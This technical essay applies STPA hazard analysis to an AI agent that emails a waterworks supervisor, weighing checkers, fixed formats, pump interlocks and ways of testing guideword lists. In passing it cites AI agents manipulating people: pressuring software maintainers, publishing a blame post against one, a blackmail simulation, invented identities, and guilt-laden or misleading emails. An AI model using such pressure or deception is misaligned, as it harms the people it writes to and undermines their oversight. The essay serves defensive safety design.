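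Omissions are much harder to check for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair differing by one error, and asked language models to judge the notes against the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, the eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. A real checker has only a single note to judge. In that setting, the best design with a tolerable false-alarm rate caught 8.3% of the omissions and flagged 6.5% of the sound notes. Telling the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing.

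Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Omissions caught | Sound notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

These results probably overstate performance somewhat. Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for the two better methods after seeing the results, and none of their thresholds carried over to notes from commercial products. Judges from another model family did better on single notes than the judges used for the first row, though they were still far worse on omissions than on additions.

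*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models reviewing answer keys noticed planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a method that traces whether a summary depends on a given fact in its source. The method scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.59 to 0.62 after an adjustment for harmless rewording.

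The detector that Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) describe in *OmitEHR* is affordable, at 3 to 13 cents and under 20 seconds per hospital summary, but its flags are hard to use. If one in twenty of the agent's emails left out something the supervisor needs, then in 1,000 emails the single-prompt method would catch 18 of the 50 omissions and wrongly flag 59 of the other 950 emails. About three in four flags would be mistaken, and whoever reviews them might soon approve them unread.

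Human checkers aren't clearly better than models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the planted errors. Unlike models, people don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than errors, but they still miss most omissions.

Messages should be easier to check at the waterworks than in a clinic because the supervisor needs only three facts. A checker can ask three closed questions, such as whether the email states the demand, and should be more accurate than the figures for clinical notes. However, a plant that can write down those three questions could also have used a form with three fields instead.

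Pressure is hard to judge from wording alone, because a true alarm can be frightening too. The checker needs the sensor readings so that it can flag urgent wording on a normal night and casual wording on a bad one. For guilt, flattery and appeals to rank, it might be enough to have a crude rule that messages about pumps can't mention anyone's mood, career or private life. That rule would have stopped the remarks about the manager and the engineer's baby with little downside, but it would not stop an agent from listing twelve true reasons to wait.

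### Changes on the receiver's side

The plant can also leave the agent's emails unchanged and give the supervisor other sources of information. The simplest is an independent display, wired directly to the pumps and mounted beside the switch, so that nobody can change pumps without seeing whether the standby is ready. This deals with false, missing and ambiguous statements about the standby, whatever their cause, including deceit. It helps less when the supervisor decides to wait, because they then have no reason to walk over to the panel. An alarm that doesn't depend on the agent would help in that case.

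A second source, such as a phone call to the engineer, can also cover facts that no sensor measures. It counts as a second source only if its information has a different origin from the first's, because two reports based on the same faulty flow meter will match even when both are wrong.

A minimum delay before a decision takes effect counters false urgency, because an instruction to switch within two minutes has little force if the panel won't accept a switch for ten minutes. The delay could be dangerous in a real emergency, so it should never apply to calling out the engineer. It has no effect on a decision to wait, which involves no action to delay.

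None of these changes addresses a threat to someone who already has the facts, because a gauge doesn't make the manager less angry. The plant could reduce that kind of pressure by not recording who ordered a call-out, or by having the manager state in writing that call-outs won't be held against anyone, but those measures constrain the manager.

### Which unsafe decisions remain possible

The table shows how many of the six unsafe combinations of state and decision an email could still cause under each arrangement. Two of the six are for waiting and four are for switching. The table covers both the rule-follower and the obedient supervisor, and assumes that the sensors are right.

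| Arrangement | Rule-follower | Obeys urging |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, no constraint | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed message set, with values entered by the agent | 6 | 6 |
| Fields from live data, with free text underneath | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed message set, with fields from live data and checked advice | 0 | 0 |
| Free text with a checker | 6 | 6 |
| Free text, with an independent display beside the pump switch | 2 | 6 |

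Together, the fixed set and the fields rule out all six unsafe decisions, but neither rules out any on its own. With only the fixed set, the agent can put false values into it. With only the fields, the agent can write underneath that the standby's sensor is faulty and the pump is fine, and the supervisor may believe that sentence over the field. The checker makes unsafe decisions rarer, but STPA is concerned with what can happen, and an email that gets past the checker can still lead to any of the six. The display stops the rule-follower from switching to a dead pump, but an email that calls the duty pump sound can still lead to waiting.

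The zero counts of unsafe decisions depend on the sensors. If the standby pump's sensor shows only that the pump has power, up to four of these decisions become possible again. A faulty flow meter on the duty pump makes the other two possible again.

### What a fixed format takes away

A language model agent can do more than a simple program that sends the plant's five templates. It can read a maintenance log, connect a slight pressure drop with a valve somebody replaced on Tuesday, and explain this to a tired person who asks a question in their own words.

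For messages that carry the decision, the objection is largely right, and the plant should accept the loss. The agent can still read and reason before choosing a template. For everything else, the plant could reasonably follow the aviation rule that free text may give information but not instructions. The agent could write its account of the valve in a report for the day shift, who have time to check it. If the supervisor asks a question at night, the agent could answer freely, with the live fields attached above the answer.

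That compromise reopens some of the gap. By the count above, free text below the fields can still lead to all six unsafe decisions, and "it passed its midnight test" was a free-text answer to a question. The plant can add a checker for these answers or wire in the independent display. It could also ban free text at night, but then the agent could not report a problem unrelated to the pumps, such as the empty chlorine tank, and under-chlorinated water would reach the town. A sixth template, ADVICE: CALL ENGINEER, REASON NOT LISTED, would cover that case. It can't lead to an unsafe decision because calling the engineer is always safe, but not every workplace has an action that is always safe.

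### Constraining the pumps instead

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* lists four things a safeguard can do: prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the loss. Most constraints on wording only make the hazard less likely. The plant may be able to prevent the hazard by changing the pumps so that no email alone can cause it.

Suppose the panel stops the duty pump only after the standby's own meter shows flow. Switching to a dead standby then leaves the duty pump running, which is safe in three of the four states where switching was unsafe. In the fourth, the duty pump is failing and demand is high, so keeping it running is unsafe, just as waiting is. Three of the six unsafe decisions remain, whichever kind of supervisor is on shift.

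If the plant also switches pumps automatically when the duty pump can't meet demand, waiting becomes safe whenever the standby is ready. Only two constraints remain, both for the night when neither pump can meet demand. If the same software also pages the engineer when the standby fails to start, no constraints remain, because even a wrong or pushy email from the agent can't cause H-1 that night. An automatic shut-off would also prevent H-1, but it would leave the firefighters without water.

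The switchover needs its own analysis because it is another controller that can act too late or at the wrong time, like the safeguard software that locked the thrust reversers on a wet runway. Paging the engineer works only if one is on call, so the calendar agent must not be able to take the engineer off call because of something it read in an email.

Not every process allows this. When an agent pressed the maintainers of an open-source project to accept its code, the process was the maintainers' judgement, so there was no equipment, such as a pump, to automate. The nearest equivalent is probably to require a second approval from someone the agent has not been writing to.

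## Testing whether the guidewords are systematic

Constraints on messages cover only the unsafe messages that analysts thought of. At the waterworks, most of those came from twenty guideword questions that nobody has tested. Their grid layout makes the questions look systematic but doesn't show that they are, because anyone can arrange a list of topics in a grid.

"Systematic" could mean any of three things, and a plant can test each of them:

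- **Coverage:** the list has a question for every part of a stated model of the receiver.
- **Agreement:** different analysts who apply the list to the same agent find the same unsafe control actions (UCAs).
- **Yield:** analysts who use the list find more UCAs than analysts who simply talk the problem over.

A list can pass one test and fail another. For example, two analysts who overlook the same UCA agree perfectly.

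### Coverage of the receiver

STPA's four types of unsafe control action logically cover every case, but a list of questions may not cover everything an email could contain, so an analyst has to check the list against a model of the reader. The check is worthless if the list came from that same model, because every part of the model will already have a question.

A more useful model comes from *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), which divides a controller into six parts to explain how it can give an unsafe command despite having correct information. The model fits the supervisor who knows that the duty pump is failing and waits anyway.

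| Part of the controller | In the supervisor | Guideword property that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | What they take their job to be | Options and authority, in part |
| Decision-making | How they weigh waiting against a call-out | Goals and costs |
| Process model | What they believe about the pumps and demand | Process |
| Interpretation | How a new message changes those beliefs | Speaker, in part |
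| Current state | Whether they are tired or busy | Attention and time |
| Other inputs | Sensor screens, alarms, a call from the engineer | None |

The last row is a real gap, and the remark about the misread gauge falls into it. An analyst can fill it with a sixth property, "other sources", and four more questions:

- **Wrong:** Does the message misstate what another source shows, or call a working one faulty?
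- **Missing:** Does it leave out that another source disagrees?
- **Excessive:** Does it make receivers doubt their own readings more than the facts justify?
- **Ambiguous:** Could the receiver be unsure whether they still need to check?

The row on responsibilities is weak too. A message such as "Your job tonight is to keep costs down" changes what the supervisor is trying to achieve without misstating any cost. Thomas notes that someone outside the controller can set its responsibilities while it is working, so the "wrong" question about options and authority should also cover whether the message misstates the receiver's job.

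After these changes the list has 24 questions and covers all six parts, but Thomas's model may have gaps of its own. He says the formal method it belongs to has caught overlooked scenarios in every application so far. That doesn't show that none remain. Repeating the check with another model, such as Thornberry's categories, would take an afternoon.

### Agreement between analysts

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a test of repeatability in which several analysts independently apply a method to the same system and their UCAs and loss scenarios are compared. The paper doesn't carry out the test, but it warns that analysts with different perspectives will draw different control structures, which affects the rest of the analysis. It therefore makes sense to run the test twice, once giving every analyst the same control structure,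 table of decisions and description of the reader, and once having them start from a plain description of the plant. If they agree only when given the same materials, the guidewords are not the main source of variation.

The closest published tests concern accident analysis. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), safety professionals used three methods to analyse the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber automated car killed a pedestrian. One method was CAST, which applies STPA's accident model to accidents that have already happened. The researchers compared the results of 30 analysts with the same analysts' results a month later, and compared the results of 10 of them with each other. All three methods produced only weak to moderate correlations, though agreement was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two.

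This was also an easy version of the task, because the researchers gave the analysts the contributory factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure. Analysts who have to find the factors themselves would probably agree less. Tests of STPA itself for predicting risks have also found weak to moderate reliability, not significantly different from that of two other methods.

Carlucci and colleagues call this kind of variation standard in qualitative safety methods, which aim to make judgements auditable rather than to eliminate them. This seems right for open questions, such as where to draw the system boundary. It is less reassuring when two analysts have the same table of decisions and the same email, and only one notices that the email leaves out the demand. An audit trail would show where they diverged, but only if somebody compares the two analyses.

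Plants can also pool the results of several analysts. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared analyses by users of a related method with a reference analysis. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results. Some apparent false alarms also turned out to be possibly credible risks. However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues that combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as fast as it adds real findings. Pooling still seems worthwhile for messages, although it takes more of the reviewer's time, because a reviewer can delete a mistaken UCA but can't review one that nobody wrote down.

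Comparing two lists of UCAs also takes judgement. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* at first matched items by identifier, so it reported total disagreement when two language models gave the same controller different names. Matching by shared words worked better, but still showed 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than matching by meaning. The paper treats the figure from matching by meaning as an upper bound, so the true agreement lies between the two figures.

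### Labelling messages as manipulative

Analysts may also disagree about whether a given email is manipulative or deceptive, and the raw rate of agreement can hide this. Suppose two analysts read the same 100 emails and each marks 10 as manipulative, but only 5 of these are the same emails. They agree on 90 emails, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Two people who each marked 10 emails at random would agree on about 82. A common measure called kappa corrects for this:

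kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports a kappa of 0.39 between a language model acting as judge and the paper's own keyword scanner. Neither was labelling manipulation, but the figure shows that two ways of scoring the same text can diverge a good deal.

Manipulation is an especially awkward label because people can disagree about it without making a mistake, as the philosophers would over the remark about the manager's mood. The guideword questions are narrower, which avoids some of this disagreement. Analysts should nearly always agree on whether an email includes the deadline for a decision. They will probably agree less on whether it puts more weight on guilt than the facts support. A plant can use kappa to measure agreement on each question and rewrite the questions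 with low scores.

### Whether the list finds more than discussion does

A fair test would randomly assign teams to use the guidewords or a blank sheet of paper, and give them the same description of the agent and the same amount of time. Reviewers would then judge all the UCAs without knowing which team wrote them.

The nearest experiment compares STPA with two older methods instead of with discussion. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure modes and effects analysis (which lists the ways each component can fail), each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or a collision-avoidance device. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in each group's report and divided by the total that all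 the methods found.

| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The groups using STPA found the most requirements but took the longest. Their lead over the groups using failure modes and effects analysis was smaller per hour of work, at 23% of the requirements against 21%. Each average comes from only three group reports. The STPA groups still missed more than half of what was found in the whole experiment, which doesn't fit well with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older techniques find. The participants were beginners with two hours of training in each method, and experienced analysts might do better.

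A test of the guidewords should count how many of the six properties each team's UCAs cover, because coverage matters as much as the total number of UCAs. A team could write thirty UCAs about false pump readings and none about messages that pressure people.

### Language models as a source of UCAs

Researchers can easily run a small version of this experiment on a language model by repeating the same request with more or less structure. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for UCAs for 38 control actions in a system that manages electricity demand. They used a plain request, a general prompt (which included telling the model that it was a safety expert), and an STPA prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA. The STPA prompt produced a share of correct UCAs about 6 percentage points higher than the general prompt did, but on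 average 1.5 fewer correct UCAs for each control action. Qi and colleagues suggest that the constraints made ChatGPT more conservative. They tried only one STPA prompt and one version of ChatGPT, and people may respond differently. Still, a structured list could narrow what analysts think of, which is a reason to let them discuss the agent freely before they see the guidewords.

ChatGPT's results also depended on how people supervised it. When Qi and colleagues asked it once to do the whole analysis, it found some new UCAs but missed some from the published human analysis. It found all the UCAs in the human analysis, and more, when they took it through STPA step by step. The results were best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question, but this method also took the most time and skill.

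In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 UCAs for the Handbook's aircraft brake example. Reviewers judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. In two earlier studies the paper cites, about half or fewer of the outputs were correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the Handbook in training.

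The reviewers rated the model's loss scenarios even more highly, judging 49 of 50 correct and useful. The control structure was that of an aircraft's brakes, but 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other examples in the Handbook, including a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers accepted all 22. Reviewers this lenient would filter out few bad scenarios at the waterworks.

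The 2:10 a.m. email had six combinations of sentence and receiver worth analysing. With 24 questions for each, a model would write 144 answers. If the error rate were the same as for UCAs, somebody would have to find and remove about 32 of them. A program can ensure that the model skips nothing. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a slot for every controller, control action and UCA type, and the model must fill each slot with either a UCA or a reason why none applies. The same approach would work for guidewords, but it wouldn't ensure that the answers are good. In one of the paper's tests, a stronger pair of models recovered all eight of the tool's governance principles from its design, and a weaker pair recovered three.

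### Estimating what everybody missed

None of these error rates measures how many UCAs the analysts or models missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams analyse the waterworks agent. One finds 30 UCAs and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, so together they know of 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the UCAs there are, then its 24 are 60% of the total:

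30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

So about 4 UCAs remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 3.

The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst counts. If a program that matches by wording recognises only 9 of the 18 shared UCAs, the estimate doubles to 80. If a reviewer strikes out 4 mistaken UCAs that only the first team found and 2 that only the second team found, it falls to 26 × 22 / 18, or about 32. The plant therefore needs to remove mistakes and match UCAs by meaning before calculating the estimate.

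A bigger problem is that the method assumes the teams work independently, and teams that share guidewords don't. The guidewords lead both teams to the same UCAs and away from the same others. This raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 60 UCAs. The guidewords point straight at 20, and each team finds each of these with probability 0.9. They barely hint at the other 40, which each team finds with probability 0.15. On average:

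- Each team finds 20 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.15 = 24 UCAs.
- The teams share 20 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.15² = 17.1 of them.
- The estimate is 24 × 24 / 17.1, or about 34.

The two teams together know of about 31 UCAs, so they would conclude that they had missed 3 when they had actually missed 29. UCAs that no question leads to don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

There is some evidence that a shared method has this effect. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an earlier comparison of four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. Analysts using CAST agreed with each other on 65% of the causal factors, while the overlap between CAST and another method was as low as 8%. The sample is very small, but the difference is large.

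The plant can reduce the problem by giving the second team a different list, or none, and by not letting both teams use the same language model. Some UCAs will still be harder for everyone to find, so the estimate is better read as a minimum.

### A back-test on real incidents

Another way to look for missed UCAs is to check whether the list would have predicted messages that agents have actually sent:

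1. Fix the list of guidewords.
2. Have somebody outside the analysis collect documented incidents and describe each system as it was the day before, including whom the agent could write to, what those people could decide and what could go wrong. The description leaves out the message and the outcome.
3. Ask analysts who don't know the incident to write UCAs, some with the list and some without.
4. Count a hit only if a UCA names the kind of content and the context closely enough that its constraint would have ruled out the real message.
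5. Record how many UCAs each analyst wrote, because someone who writes 500 will hit almost anything.

The Matplotlib attack shows how strict the fourth point needs to be. "The agent provides an inappropriate comment" is too vague to count as a hit, but "The agent publishes a post blaming a maintainer for prejudice after he has refused its code" does count. The guideword question about fear, guilt and blame could lead an analyst to the second statement, but only if the description mentions that the agent can publish a blog and the analyst lists the public as a receiver. A miss might therefore come from a flaw in the control structure and not in the guidewords.

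But that incident can't count as evidence for the list, because anyone who knows about it will easily find a question that fits. The same applies to the blackmail simulation and to the invented identities used to pressure a maintainer. A proper test needs incidents that the list's author had not heard of. If a language model does the analysis, the incidents also need to be more recent than its training data.

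Documented incidents are also a skewed sample, because people notice a public attack more readily than an email that leaves out the demand. The plant could add its own near misses, such as nights when the supervisor opened the sensor screens by chance and found that an email had been wrong. The sample will still be small, so even if analysts identify nine of ten incidents, the true rate could be as low as about 56%.

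### Tactics that nobody has seen yet

One objection to the whole approach is that a fixed list will always miss new tactics. Manipulators keep inventing them, and a model that learns from which emails get results may find wordings that no human has thought of.

The guidewords list the places where a message can affect the receiver's decision, rather than specific tactics, and a new tactic still has to work through one of those places. An analyst who has never heard of a chatbot saying that it has "one more thing" to tell a departing user can still ask whether a message uses up the receiver's time. With invented supporters, the receiver is mistaken about who wrote a message. The list can stay short because an analyst can add each new tactic as an example under an existing question.

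The reply fails if the model of the receiver lacks the part that the tactic works on. The original twenty questions did not ask about other sources of information, so they would not have covered a tactic aimed at those sources. The list also assumes a human reader. A language model such as the calendar agent may change its behaviour because of text that means nothing to a person, and questions about guilt or flattery may not help an analyst find such text.

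The guidewords also miss harm that no single message causes. Fifty accurate emails over a winter might lead the supervisor to stop checking, even though each one passes all 24 questions. An analyst would have to treat the whole series as the control action, as with a conversation that goes on too long. Some harm also doesn't depend on what the receiver decides, as with a leaked password.

The questions may also be so broad that they fit anything. Almost any successful tactic gives some consideration more weight than it deserves, so an analyst can always file it under goals and costs afterwards, but that doesn't show that the question would have led anyone to the tactic beforehand. A plant should therefore count a new tactic as found with the list only if an analyst using the list wrote down the UCA before hearing about the incident.
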